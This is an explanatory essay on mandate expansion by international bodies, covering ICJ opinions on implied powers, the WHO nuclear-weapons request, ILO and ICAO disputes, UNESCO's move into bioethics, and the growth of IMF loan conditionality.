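# Mandate expansion by international technical bodies and legal safeguards against it

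## What an organization's mandate is and how it can grow

Mandate expansion is the growth of an international organization's tasks or powers beyond what its founding text describes. Critics call it "mission creep", while defenders usually call it adaptation to problems the founders did not foresee. It has happened in lending, public health, arms inspection and peacekeeping, and often in technical bodies. These are organizations, or organs of them, whose authority rests on expertise, such as inspectorates, standard-setters and secretariats. The International Monetary Fund, for example, was created in 1944 to oversee a system of fixed exchange rates and later began negotiating with borrowing governments over their domestic economic policy. A government deciding whether to join a new body has to consider both what it is agreeing to now and what the body may be doing in twenty years.

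### The founding text and the powers in it

States almost always create an international organization by treaty. This treaty, called the constituent instrument, sets out the organization's purposes, organs and powers. The United Nations Charter is one example. An organization's mandate is somewhat broader, because it includes the tasks and powers given by later valid decisions as well as those in the constituent instrument. The *Vienna Convention* (1986) on treaties involving international organizations defines an organization's "rules" to include the founding text, the decisions and resolutions adopted under it, and "established practice". A lawyer who wants to know what a long-standing organization may do therefore has to examine its resolutions and practice as well as the treaty.

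Unlike a state, which has general authority without any treaty, an international organization has only the powers its members gave it for particular purposes. This is called the principle of speciality. *Some Preliminary Remarks on the Conferral by States of Powers* (Sarooshi, 2003) argues that, in law, the members confer these powers collectively through the treaty, and that a state does so only when it ratifies. *The Teleological Turn in the Law of International Organisations* (Clark, 2021) compares the arrangement to a bargain in which states give up some freedom of action in return for the pursuit of a shared goal. The goal then both justifies the organization's powers and limits them. But an organization also needs a goal to make its own decisions, so the clause that states the goal, though meant to confine the staff, also gives them a reason to do more.

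Drafters who worry about mandate expansion can use enumerated competences, which means listing an organization's powers one by one and granting only those on the list. No list is complete, though, and courts have filled the gaps by recognizing implied powers, which are unlisted powers that an organization needs to carry out its listed tasks.

### Reparation for Injuries

The leading case on implied powers arose from attacks on UN personnel. In September 1948, gunmen in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine. That December, the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could bring an international claim against a state responsible for such an injury, for the damage to the UN itself and for the damage to the victim or his heirs. The Court replied in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), an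 advisory opinion, which is not binding but carries great weight.

The Charter had no article on either kind of claim, and it did not settle whether the UN was an international legal person, an entity able to hold rights under international law and enforce them. The International Court of Justice took up that question first. It noted that the members had given the organization organs with special tasks, undertaken to assist it, granted it legal capacity and immunities on their territory, and provided for treaties between the UN and its members. The Court reasoned that such an organization could not carry out its founders' intentions without legal personality, but added that this did not make it a state, still less "a super-State". The Court then concluded that the UN could bring claims, because it could not work effectively if each one required joint action by fifty-eight or more foreign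 ministries. The judges agreed unanimously that the UN could claim for damage to itself.

The claim for damage to the victim was harder, because by tradition a person's own state brings such a claim. The Court's test was that an organization has, besides its written powers, those that come to it "by necessary implication" because they are "essential to the performance of its duties". The judges cited a 1926 opinion about the International Labour Organization as precedent. The Court reasoned that the UN has to send agents into dangerous places. An agent's home state may have no legal ground for a claim or may not want to make one, and some agents have no state at all. An agent who must rely on his own government for protection may also find it hard to act independently of that government, as Article 100 of the Charter requires of UN staff. The Court concluded, by eleven votes to four, that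 the UN could also claim for the damage to the victim.

Judge Hackworth, one of the four, accepted the first claim as a proper use of implied powers but rejected the second. He wrote that the UN is an organization of "delegated and enumerated powers" and that an implied power must be necessary to the exercise of a power that the members expressly granted. He saw no such necessity, because the victim's state could still bring a claim in the usual way, and the UN could compensate its agent under its own policy and recover the money as part of its own loss. The majority had accepted that last point, so its case for the second claim depends mostly on the argument from the agent's independence.

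Both sides accepted implied powers but disagreed about whether to infer them from an organization's express powers or from its purpose. Suppose a treaty creates an inspectorate to detect cheating, and its only express power is to visit declared sites. On Hackworth's approach, inspectors may bring cameras and take samples on those visits, because the visits would be useless otherwise. If powers are inferred from the inspectorate's purpose, a lawyer can argue that inspectors may also visit undeclared sites.

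The majority's approach became the orthodox one. Clark places it in a wider shift after the Second World War, when international judges moved from reading founding treaties as contracts between sovereigns to reasoning from an organization's purposes. He warns that the more abstractly judges state the purpose, the less certain the law becomes. Gadkowski (2022), in *Limitations to the Implied Powers of International Organizations*, identifies the main limits on implied powers as necessity, the express powers already in the treaty, and the fundamental rules of international law. Necessity is the most important of these, but it can be read strictly or loosely. Gadkowski quotes the American Chief Justice John Marshall, who wrote in *McCulloch v. Maryland* that the word "admits of all degrees of comparison".

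### The routes by which a mandate grows

Formal amendment is the most visible way to expand a mandate. Members agree on new text and then, in most cases, ratify it under their own constitutions, which can take years. Many treaties allow quicker changes to technical details. The International Law Commission (2018), a UN body of legal experts, describes tacit acceptance and opt-out procedures, which let a change take effect without another round of ratification and are common for annexes that list substances or species. The choice between formal amendment and a quicker procedure would be more pressing for an AI body, because a rule such as a compute threshold (a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) could be out of date before members had ratified it.

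Most mandate growth involves no new treaty text. An organization's organs routinely have to decide what their founding text allows, usually without court review. Sarooshi observes that organizations were cautious about this at first and have since read their own powers more expansively, in ways that blur the role of state consent. The Institute of International Law, an association of international lawyers, adopted the resolution *Limits to Evolutive Interpretation of the Constituent Instruments of the Organizations* (2021) out of concern about where such readings must stop. The resolution addresses how organs in the UN system interpret their own texts.

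If an organ repeats an interpretation and the members go along with it, the interpretation becomes subsequent practice, which is what members and organs do under a treaty after it is made. Such practice can count as evidence of what the treaty means. Article 12 of the Charter bars the General Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Security Council is dealing with it. Over the decades the Assembly took up such disputes anyway, and in 2004 the Court treated its accepted practice as consistent with the article. It is less clear whether practice can also change a treaty. Delegates to the Vienna conference on the law of treaties voted 53 to 15, with 26 abstentions, to delete a draft article that would have allowed it. The International Law Commission found that international courts have since mostly avoided recognizing such changes, though the Court has accepted interpretations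 that are hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of the words. The distinction matters to a state that objects, because it can vote on an amendment and decline to ratify it, while an interpretation may take effect if the state merely stays silent.

Members can also openly vote to give an organization new tasks. In 1990 the parties to the London convention on dumping at sea resolved that it covered the disposal of low-level radioactive waste under the seabed if the waste was put there from the sea, and three years later they based an amendment on that resolution. States can even give an organization a task through a treaty unconnected with its founding. Sarooshi gives the example of the peace treaty with Italy after the Second World War, which provided that the UN General Assembly would decide the future of Italy's African colonies if the four main Allied powers could not agree on it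 within a year. They could not agree, and the Assembly accepted the task.

In an emergency, an organization's officials often act before its members approve, because delay would be harmful. The members then approve the step afterwards or let it stand. Some scholars call this an "authority leap".

The last way a mandate can grow is through another organization's law. Two UN agencies founded the Codex Alimentarius Commission in the early 1960s to write food standards, which governments were free to ignore. Since 1995, a World Trade Organization agreement on food safety and animal and plant health has generally required WTO members to base their food-safety rules on Codex standards where these exist. A member that wants stricter protection has to justify it scientifically. Codex standards are still voluntary under Codex's own rules, but a government that departs from one may now have to defend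 itself in a trade dispute.

### Rival explanations

One explanation is that staff can expand their organization's mandate when states cannot monitor them closely. States delegate tasks that they lack the time or expertise to do themselves, so they also struggle to monitor how the work is done. The political scientist Littoz-Monnet, in *International bureaucracies’ competence creep into bioethics*, summarizes research in which officials interpret their mandates generously, obstruct monitoring by states and look for outside allies. She also cites Roland Vaubel's argument that uncertainty during the debt crisis of the 1980s let international officials redefine their own tasks. If this explanation is right, we would expect staff to propose new work before members ask for it.

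Another explanation is organizational culture, which can expand a mandate without anyone scheming to do so. In *Rules for the World* (2004), the best-known statement of this view, Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argue that secretariats tend to define problems and solutions in ways that call for more work by international organizations. Officials who see themselves as neutral experts applying general rules will find new places to apply them, and can do so in good faith. Tighter monitoring would do little to limit this growth, since the staff are hiding nothing.

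The third explanation attributes mandate growth to states. An older school of international relations treated organizations as instruments of their members, or as reflections of the distribution of power among them. On that view, a mandate grows when enough states, or the strongest ones, want it to. There is plenty of evidence for this, since Sarooshi finds that states themselves have conferred increasingly broad powers. But a members' vote is weaker evidence of state control than it seems, because staff often draft the text, and even a unanimous resolution can originate with the secretariat.

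### UNESCO and bioethics

The history of bioethics at UNESCO is some of the best evidence for the staff-driven explanation. UNESCO's constitution commits the UN agency to promoting collaboration through education, science and culture to further respect for justice and human rights. According to *International Bureaucracy in Bioethics* (2020), the Graduate Institute's interview with Littoz-Monnet, no UN agency had a mandate in bioethics in the late 1980s, and UNESCO lacked the expertise to work on it.

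The push came from the director-general, Federico Mayor, a biochemist who was worried by attempts in the United States to patent parts of the human genome and wanted an international text on the subject. In Littoz-Monnet's account, officials first presented bioethics as a human rights issue, which UNESCO's constitution did cover, and then brought in the expertise they lacked. In 1993 UNESCO set up an International Bioethics Committee of 36 experts to work out how to draft the text. Four Nobel laureates served on it. States nominated the members, but the director-general chose among the nominees and prepared the agenda with the committee's bureau. The committee drafted a declaration on the human genome, which was adopted in 1997, and two more declarations followed in 2003 and 2005. UNESCO did not add a committee of government representatives until 1998, after the first declaration.

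Littoz-Monnet argues that the experts gave the secretariat the capacity to act and lent its proposals scientific authority. She also argues that they kept contested moral questions out of political debate by making them look technical, and that the national ethics committees UNESCO helped to found became a constituency for its work. In the 2020 interview, she describes another tactic, which she calls "naturalisation", in which officials never announce that they are taking over a new field and behave as if the work followed obviously from the global nature of the problem.

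The case for what Mayor did is fairly strong, because the patent claims were real and no other global body was writing rules. The case against is that the World Health Organization was a more natural home for the subject, and that a panel of scientists, with few ethicists on it, settled questions that citizens might have expected their legislatures to debate. There are also two reasons to doubt that the episode was purely a triumph of staff over states. Much of the evidence comes from interviews with UNESCO officials and committee members, who may well rate their own role highly, and the declarations are not binding. When UNESCO explored a binding convention on human cloning between 2008 and 2011, the member states could not agree and the idea lapsed. UNESCO kept working on bioethics, and its evaluation covering 2010 to 2016 found that standard-setting still drove the programme.

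### Five kinds of safeguard

Officials do not always treat the limits of a mandate as binding. According to Martha's *Mandate Issues in the Activities of the International Fund for Agricultural Development*, mandate questions can impose constraints, create demands for action, or be ignored when politics requires it. States that want firmer limits have tried five main devices.

- Listed powers. The drafters enumerate what the body may do and withhold the rest.
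- Time limits. A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the members renew it. Under tacit renewal the power continues unless someone objects in time.
- Legal challenge. A state, or sometimes a private party, asks a court or tribunal to rule that an act was ultra vires, meaning beyond the legal powers of the body that acted.
- Fresh consent. A new power applies only to those states that separately accept it, for instance by ratifying a protocol.
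- Control of money. Members limit what a body can do by limiting what it can spend. They have more room to do this with voluntary or earmarked money than with assessed contributions, the membership dues that states are legally obliged to pay.

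## What courts have done when an agency's powers were disputed

International courts have rarely found that an agency went beyond its powers. In the leading example, the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the International Court of Justice in 1993 whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful. The Court declined to answer in 1996 because it considered the question outside the WHO's work. It has never refused any other request for an advisory opinion.

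### The WHO and nuclear weapons

By 1993 the WHO had worked on nuclear war for about a decade. A committee of medical experts reported on the subject in 1983, and a group working for the WHO's director-general updated the report in 1987. The group concluded that preventing nuclear war was the only way to deal with its health effects, but added that it was not its place to outline the political steps. In May 1993 the World Health Assembly, where every member state has a vote, reasoned that prevention required clarity about the law. So it asked the Court whether, given the health and environmental effects, a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO constitution.

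The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* starts from Article 96 of the UN Charter, which sets three conditions for a request from a specialized agency. The General Assembly must have authorized the agency to ask for opinions, the question must be a legal one, and it must arise within the scope of the agency's activities. The WHO met the first condition through its 1948 agreement with the UN. Some states argued that its request failed the second because the question was really political. The Court disagreed, holding that a question with political aspects can still be a legal one, whatever the motives for asking it.

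The request failed on the third condition. Article 2 of the WHO constitution lists 22 functions, and the Court found that none of them refers to the legality of an activity that endangers health. It accepted that the WHO may study the health effects of nuclear weapons and take measures to protect people from them. But the Assembly had asked about legality, and the Court reasoned that the WHO's work does not depend on whether the use of such weapons is lawful. A bomb would cause the same burns and radiation sickness either way, and doctors would need the same plans to treat them. The Court answered the argument from prevention by saying that the WHO could take only preventive steps that fall within its listed functions.

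The judges then considered whether the WHO had the power by implication. They restated the principle of speciality, which they took from a 1927 opinion on the European Commission of the Danube. Under that opinion, the Danube commission had only the functions that its founding text gave it, but could exercise them to the full. The judges also applied the "necessary implication" test from *Reparation for Injuries*, which the Court had used in 1949 to enlarge the UN's powers. This time the Court used it to restrict the WHO's powers, finding that the purpose of protecting health did not necessarily imply a power to address the legality of weapons.

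The last main step in the Court's reasoning concerned the division of labour within the UN system. The Charter gives the UN itself general powers and links it to specialized agencies with powers over particular sectors. The Court held that the WHO's responsibilities are confined to public health and "cannot encroach on the responsibilities of other parts" of the system, and that the use of force and disarmament belong to the UN. It reasoned that the idea of a specialized agency would lose almost all meaning if an agency had only to show that a weapon could affect its objectives. The Food and Agriculture Organization, for example, could then have asked the same question because fallout ruins crops.

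Supporters of the request also argued that the WHO's own practice supported it and that the World Health Assembly had adopted the resolution by the required majority. On the first argument, the International Court of Justice found that earlier WHO resolutions dealt with the effects of nuclear weapons and never with their legality, and that one contested resolution could not amount to a practice on its own. On the second, courts normally presume that an organization's acts are valid, but the Court held that correct procedure cannot make an ultra vires act valid. The UN General Assembly had "welcomed" the request, but the Court treated this as political support that did not change the result. This part of the opinion is the most useful to a state that fears a widening mandate, because under it a majority of members cannot give an agency a new field just by voting for it.

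The vote was eleven to three. Judge Shahabuddeen dissented mainly because he thought the majority had misread the question. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*, he took the WHO to be asking only whether a member that used nuclear weapons would breach the WHO's constitution, which he thought an organization could properly ask about its members. Judge Weeramantry argued that the question concerned states' duties on health and the environment as well as under the WHO constitution. He pointed out that even neutral countries would turn to the WHO after a nuclear attack, since their health services could not cope. Judge Koroma stressed that the WHO deals mostly in preventive medicine. Judge Oda, who voted with the majority, noted that the WHO's Legal Counsel had repeatedly warned the delegates that the organization was not competent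 to ask the question.

The dissenters had a point that a clear legal ban might protect health by making a nuclear attack less likely, though the majority was surely right that treating victims does not depend on whether the attack was legal. The Court never really denied the point about prevention. It answered that this kind of prevention was the UN's job. The division of labour between the UN and its agencies therefore supports more of the ruling than the distinction between the health effects of nuclear weapons and their legality does.

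The General Assembly had put a similar question in December 1994, and the Court answered it in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), on the same day that it refused the WHO's request. Under Article 96 the Assembly may ask about "any legal question", without the limit that applies to agencies, and the Charter expressly lets it consider disarmament. As a minister told the Oireachtas (1996), the Irish parliament, the Court ruled by its president's casting vote that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict. It could not decide whether either would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. The states that wanted an answer therefore lost very little by the refusal, which may have made it easier for the judges to enforce the WHO's limits.

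### Farm labour and ship-owning nations

Two 1922 opinions on the International Labour Organization (ILO) were precursors to the 1996 opinion. The ILO's founding text, part of the Treaty of Versailles, referred to industry but did not mention agriculture. When the ILO took up the working conditions of farm labourers, France objected, and the Council of the League of Nations asked the Permanent Court of International Justice, the present Court's predecessor, for its opinion. The judges sided with the ILO. They read "industry" broadly and noted that no party had raised the point between the signing of the treaty in June 1919 and October 1921. The present Court still relies on this opinion for the rule that a subject is not excluded merely because the text does not mention it.

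France then obtained a second opinion, on whether the ILO could examine proposals for organizing and developing methods of agricultural production. The judges said it could not, but added that it could still consider the effects on production when it dealt with labour conditions. The ILO could therefore propose limits on a farmhand's working day even if the harvest suffered, but it could not take up crop rotation as a subject of its own. Under the two opinions, an organization may extend its existing task to people whom its founding text does not name, but it may not adopt another task just because it is connected to the existing one.

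In a 1960 opinion, the International Court of Justice found by nine votes to five that the assembly of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization, now the International Maritime Organization, had not followed the organization's convention when it elected its Maritime Safety Committee. The convention required at least eight of the committee's fourteen members to be "the largest ship-owning nations". In 1959 the assembly left out Liberia and Panama, which ranked third and eighth by registered tonnage. Other maritime states argued that foreigners owned most of those ships and had registered them there for convenience, and that the word "elected" gave the assembly a choice. The Court held that the test was the tonnage on a country's register.

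The organization complied. In 1961 its assembly dissolved the committee, elected a new one that included Liberia and Panama, and confirmed the measures the old committee had taken. The episode shows that an opinion can be effective without being binding. But the assembly had itself asked for the opinion, and a new election was easy to hold. An expansion that had already produced a large staff and years of decisions would be harder to undo.

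### Who can bring a challenge

All these cases reached a court because an organ of an international organization asked for an opinion. The General Assembly and the Security Council can ask the International Court of Justice about any legal question. Other UN organs and specialized agencies can ask about legal questions within their fields if the General Assembly has authorized them. The agreements that authorize the ILO and the WHO exclude questions about their relations with the UN and other agencies, so neither can use an advisory opinion to settle a dispute with another agency over which of them is responsible for a subject.

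A single state cannot ask the Court for an opinion, and it cannot sue the organization there, because only states can be parties to contentious cases. A state that loses a vote on a new power has to persuade a majority in some authorized organ to request an opinion, and this will often be the same majority that outvoted it. Some founding texts, such as Article 75 of the WHO constitution, also provide for the Court to hear disputes between states about what the text means. But the state would need to find another member to sue, and the judgment would bind only the two of them.

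Organizations usually follow advisory opinions even where no treaty makes them binding, because it is awkward to keep doing what the Court has called unlawful. A reasonable argument for keeping access this narrow is that if any outvoted member could take a decision to court, a determined minority could tie up an organization's work for years. The WHO's request took almost three years even though the Court refused it. The drawback is that judges rarely review the expansions that a majority favours, which are the ones an outvoted state is most likely to worry about.

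### Appeals from the ICAO Council

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, is the main exception. Under Article 84 of its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, a state can bring a dispute about the treaty to the ICAO Council, whose members are governments. The losing side can appeal to the Court. In *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction* (2025), Foysal notes that no other treaty in force provides for this kind of appeal to the Court. The Court's decision is final and binding, and in most matters an appeal suspends the Council's decision until the Court has ruled. A single state can therefore obtain a binding ruling on whether the Council exceeded its powers, although its formal opponent is the other state, not ICAO.

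States have used the appeal procedure mostly to argue that the Council had no jurisdiction, and they lost in both disputes the Court has decided. In 1971 India banned Pakistani aircraft from its airspace after hijackers took an Indian plane to Lahore. Pakistan complained to the Council, and India replied that the aviation treaties no longer applied between the two countries. The Court dismissed India's appeal in 1972 by fourteen votes to two. It also observed that the right of appeal gave it some supervision over the Council, which the Council could find reassuring.

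The 2020 judgments dealt more directly with scope. Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft in 2017. They argued that the real dispute was about Qatar's alleged support for terrorism, which an aviation body had no authority to judge. The Court upheld the Council's jurisdiction by fifteen votes to one. It held that a dispute about aviation remains one even when it is part of a larger dispute, and that the Council may examine outside matters only to decide a case within its jurisdiction. The case note *Appeal relating to the jurisdiction of the ICAO Council* (2021) finds that the judgments reinforced those of 1972. They are also consistent with the WHO opinion, because the entire question in that case was outside the agency's field.

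The appeal over Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 goes further than either. The plane was shot down over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought a complaint against Russia, and in May 2025 the ICAO Council found that Russia had failed to meet its obligations under air law. ICAO (2025) described this as the Council's first decision on the merits of a dispute between members. Russia appealed the decision in September 2025.

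Russia's main argument about the Council's powers rests on Article 89 of the Chicago Convention, which preserves states' "freedom of action" in case of war. According to Pezzano's *Can an aggressor invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (2026), Russia contends that the convention does not apply to states' conduct in armed conflict, so the Council had nothing to decide. The Council had interpreted the convention's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft as allowing only force that complies with the UN Charter or the laws of war. Pezzano argues that an aggressor should not be able to rely on Article 89, but concedes that this would be hard to apply to eastern Ukraine in 2014, because no authoritative body has found that Russia was already the aggressor there.

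Russia also objects to the way the Council works. In *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*, the state agency TASS quotes the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, who complained that the Council's members represent governments and are not independent judges. She said that the Council "misused its mandate", in particular by telling Russia to negotiate over reparations. She is right about the membership, but Russia accepted this procedure when it joined the convention, and Foysal notes that Russia took no part in the final phase of the Council's proceedings. He expects the Court to re-examine both the facts and the law for the first time, because the Council gave reasons for this decision and had not done so in the earlier cases.

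Russia filed its full written argument on 29 June 2026. In early November the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026) that, according to the foreign ministry, the appeal had nine grounds, the Council's decision was suspended and the case had moved to the merits. The Court has not yet ruled. Iran has also appealed. Its application to the International Court of Justice (2025) contests a Council ruling on Iran's preliminary objection in the case over Flight PS752. If either appeal succeeds on jurisdiction, the Court will have cut back the Council's powers for the first time.

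### The right to strike

In May 2026 the Court ruled on an expansion by interpretation that began more than sixty years earlier. ILO Convention 87, a 1948 treaty, protects the freedom of workers and employers to form organizations but does not mention strikes. In 1959 the ILO's Committee of Experts, a 20-member panel that reviews how states apply ILO treaties, suggested that a ban on strikes might conflict with the convention. By 1992 it had concluded that the convention covers strike action.

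Employers, who have a formal role in the ILO alongside governments and unions, limited the effect of this reading for years without going to court. From 1989 their representatives objected both to the reading and to the experts' authority to make it. They argued that the Committee's terms of reference did not cover interpretation, which the ILO constitution reserves for the Court, and that changing this would require amending the constitution. In 2012 they refused to discuss cases that involved the right to strike. As a result, the conference committee that takes up the experts' findings examined no cases of non-compliance that year, and it has since left the right to strike out of its conclusions on Convention 87.

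After negotiations failed, the ILO's Governing Body voted in November 2023 to ask the International Court of Justice whether ILO Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. The draft resolution had included a second question, on whether the Committee of Experts was competent to find such a right and define its limits, but the Governing Body dropped it before the vote. The Court held hearings from 6 to 8 October 2025. It answered yes by ten votes to four in *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), with Judges Tomka, Abraham, Xue and Hmoud voting against.

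The majority reasoned that a strike can fall within the ordinary meaning of the "activities" that the convention lets workers' organizations arrange for themselves, and that protecting strikes fits the convention's purpose. The records of the 1947 and 1948 negotiations were inconclusive because the delegates had mostly discussed strikes by public officials.

The Court's treatment of subsequent practice is the most relevant part for mandate expansion. A large majority of the parties had accepted the experts' reading, but the Court held that it could not find an agreement among the parties because some had opposed it. An objecting state could therefore block the strongest form of the argument from practice. The Court still used the majority's practice as supplementary evidence, and said that it could give "great weight" to the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies, though it was not obliged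 to follow them. Saint Lucia had not joined either of the two UN human rights covenants on which the Court relied, and the Court inferred its acceptance partly from the lack of any sign that it had objected. A government that disagrees with an expert body's reading is therefore well advised to put its objection on record, even though the objection may not prevail.

The opinion does not settle what the right to strike covers or what limits states may set. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) calls the opinion a turning point but probably not the end of the argument. Some participants had asked the Court to consider who has the authority to define the right, but it declined because the Governing Body had deliberately removed that question from its request. The employers lost on the meaning of the convention, but the Court did not address their older objection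 that the experts had no mandate to interpret it.

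## The International Monetary Fund and the spread of loan conditions

Under the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), disputes about the treaty's meaning go to the Fund's own Executive Board, which also approves its loans, whereas disputes about the ILO's constitution go to the International Court of Justice. The Fund lends to countries that are running short of foreign currency, and it usually releases the money only if the government changes its policies, a practice called conditionality. The 1944 treaty did not describe this practice. By the late 1990s, IMF conditions covered matters far removed from exchange rates, such as the sale of a cocoa-buying company in Ghana, and the Fund has tried several times since to narrow them.

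### How conditions entered the treaty

Under the original Articles of Agreement, the IMF's founding treaty, a member could obtain foreign currency by declaring that it needed the money for payments consistent with the treaty. During the negotiations, John Maynard Keynes and the British delegation had wanted countries to be able to draw on the Fund almost automatically, up to a limit. American officials, whose country would supply most of the usable currency, had wanted the Fund to be able to refuse. The treaty did not clearly settle whether it could.

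Over the next few years, the Executive Board settled the question in favour of the American position through a series of interpretations. In 1946, at the request of the United States, it ruled that the Fund could lend only to help temporarily with payments deficits. In 1948 it held that the Fund could challenge a member's declaration of need. In February 1952 it made access depend on whether the member's policies would solve its payments problem soon enough for it to repay. That year Belgium obtained one of the first stand-by arrangements, which assure a country that it can draw up to a set amount within a set period. By the late 1950s the Fund was paying out many of these loans in instalments, and it could withhold later ones if the borrower missed a target such as a ceiling on central bank credit.

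Members wrote loan conditions into the Fund's treaty only after the Fund had begun using them. An amendment that took effect in 1969 required the Fund to adopt lending policies that would help members solve their payments problems and provide "adequate safeguards" for its money. Another, in force from 1978, mentioned stand-by arrangements by name. Since then it has been hard to argue that conditionality in itself is beyond the Fund's legal powers. But neither amendment listed the policies that the Fund could ask for, so the debate shifted to how far the conditions could go.

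The Board has tried to answer that question in guidelines. The IMF's *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2025), a staff presentation, dates them to 1968, 1979 and 2002. The first set followed complaints from developing countries that Britain had received a large loan in 1967 on easier terms than theirs. The 1979 guidelines dealt with performance criteria, the targets that a borrower must meet to receive its next instalment. These would normally cover only macroeconomic variables, such as credit and the budget deficit, and anything the Articles specifically required. Staff could add other criteria only in exceptional cases, when a measure's macroeconomic impact made it essential to the programme. The Fund also undertook to give due regard to each country's social and political objectives.

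### Structural conditions and the Indonesian programme

The 1979 limits suited the loans the IMF made at the time. According to the IMF, its conditions were largely macroeconomic until the early 1980s. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (2007) dates the move beyond macroeconomic conditions to the mid-1980s, when the Fund began lending to poor countries for longer periods. In the 1990s, the Fund also began lending to the former communist economies. Programmes for these countries increasingly included structural conditions, which require changes to laws, institutions or the way a sector works, rather than just a target for the budget or the money supply.

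The best-known example is Indonesia. The Fund approved a loan of about $10 billion in November 1997, after the currency, the rupiah, had lost much of its value. The first programme failed to restore confidence, and on 15 January 1998 President Suharto signed a much wider one. Its fifty points covered interest rates, the budget and failing banks, as one would expect. Indonesia also promised to:

- abolish the Clove Support and Marketing Board, which had a monopoly on the clove trade
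- end the tax and credit privileges of a "national car" project
- stop public support for the state aircraft maker's projects
- break up restrictive marketing arrangements in cement, paper and plywood
- confine the state food agency's monopoly to rice, which opened up the trade in sugar and wheat flour
- drop local-content rules for dairy products
- bring the reforestation fund into the government budget.

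Morris Goldstein, a former IMF research official, later counted about 140 structural commitments at the programme's peak. Some targeted businesses tied to President Suharto. His son Tommy controlled the clove monopoly and the car project, and a close friend dominated the plywood trade. Supporters of the conditions argued that investors had fled partly because they expected the state to protect well-connected firms at public expense, so only visible action against those firms would bring the money back. Some Indonesian officials had wanted the same reforms for years.

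The economist Martin Feldstein objected in 1998 that the Fund was using a currency crisis to remake economies. He proposed that the Fund ask whether a reform was needed to restore access to foreign capital, and whether it would demand the same reform of a large industrial country. Closing Indonesia's clove monopoly would fail the first test on most readings, since it neither earns dollars nor makes a bank solvent. The long list of conditions also gave Suharto many promises that he could publicly break. The rupiah fell further within days of the signing, but bank runs, unpaid company debts and doubts about who would succeed Suharto were also driving it down, so the fall does not prove that the extra conditions did harm. An internal IMF evaluation in 2003 nonetheless came close to Feldstein's view, advising the Fund not to use a crisis to force through long-delayed reforms unless they were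 critical to ending the crisis or preventing another.

### The limits of 2000 and 2002

By then the Fund had adopted new limits. In September 2000 the managing director, who heads the staff, issued an interim note requiring structural conditions to be "macro-relevant", meaning that they affected the wider economy. Two years later the Executive Board replaced this note and the 1979 guidelines. The 2002 guidelines called for "parsimony" in the number of conditions and generally allowed a condition only if it was "of critical importance" for achieving the programme's goals. Under staff guidance, a measure was critical if the Fund expected the programme to miss its goals without it. The sale of a loss-making railway would easily pass the 2000 test, because the losses burden the budget, but it would pass the 2002 test only if the Fund expected the programme to miss its goals without the sale.

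The Board also decided that conditions would normally stay within the Fund's core areas of budgets, money, exchange rates and the financial system. Staff who went outside these areas had to give a more detailed explanation and were expected to let the World Bank, the IMF's sister organization for development lending, lead the work.

### What the evaluators counted

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office, which reviews the Fund's work separately from its management, then checked whether the limits had worked. Its 2007 study used a database of 7,139 structural conditions from 216 programmes that the Fund approved for 94 countries between 1995 and 2004. The evaluators also graded 1,306 conditions from 43 programmes by how much lasting change each would bring, studied 13 countries in depth through interviews and documents, and surveyed staff.

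Programmes had an average of about 17 structural conditions per year in both 1997–2000 and 2001–04. The average fell from about 16 to 15 in programmes for poor countries and rose from 18 to 19 in the others, but neither change was statistically significant.

Conditions did shift away from privatization and trade towards taxation, control of public spending and the financial sector, which the 2002 guidelines treated as core work. But about a third of conditions still fell outside the core. For example, Moldova's programme called for a law allowing the sale of five wineries, and Mali had to sign an agreement to privatize its tobacco and match company before its loan could begin. The evaluators also found that programme documents explained the need for particular conditions no better after the reform than before.

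Many of the conditions achieved little. Fewer than 5 percent would have brought lasting change by themselves, and more than 40 percent required only steps such as preparing a plan or a draft law. Governments met 54 percent on time, compared with more than 80 percent of macroeconomic targets. Compliance was 58 percent in the core areas and 43 percent elsewhere, probably in part because the finance ministries and central banks that negotiate with the Fund do not run the other sectors. Further reform followed in about 55 percent of the sectors covered, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the government had met the conditions. The evaluators could not tell what would have happened without the conditions, so some may have worked, but there is little evidence that a long list was worth the intrusion.

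The IMF Independent Evaluation Office proposed a cap of four or five structural conditions per year. It also recommended dropping structural benchmarks, the weaker type of condition, which a government could miss without needing a formal waiver from the Board. The Fund did not introduce a cap. In 2009 it abolished structural performance criteria, the stronger type, and kept the benchmarks. A missed reform therefore no longer stops a loan automatically, which gives borrowers some relief, but the change did not narrow the subjects a condition may cover.

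### Later counts and what they measure

Eurodad, a network of European campaign groups on debt and development, reported in 2014 that the number of conditions was rising. It examined 23 programmes the Fund had approved since late 2011 and counted an average of 19.5 structural conditions per programme, compared with 13.7 in 2005–07. These averages cover whole programmes, so they are not directly comparable with the evaluators' annual counts. For example, a three-year programme with ten new conditions a year has thirty in total.

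In 2016, the sociologist Alexandros Kentikelenis and his co-authors Thomas Stubbs and Lawrence King assembled a much larger record of 55,465 conditions from loan agreements with 131 countries between 1985 and 2014. They counted macroeconomic targets as well as structural measures. They found that the number of conditions had been rising again since the 2008 financial crisis and that the Fund had brought back many reforms it claimed it no longer promoted. Their total cannot be compared directly with the evaluators' 17 a year, but their data cover a longer period and do not depend on the Fund's own classification.

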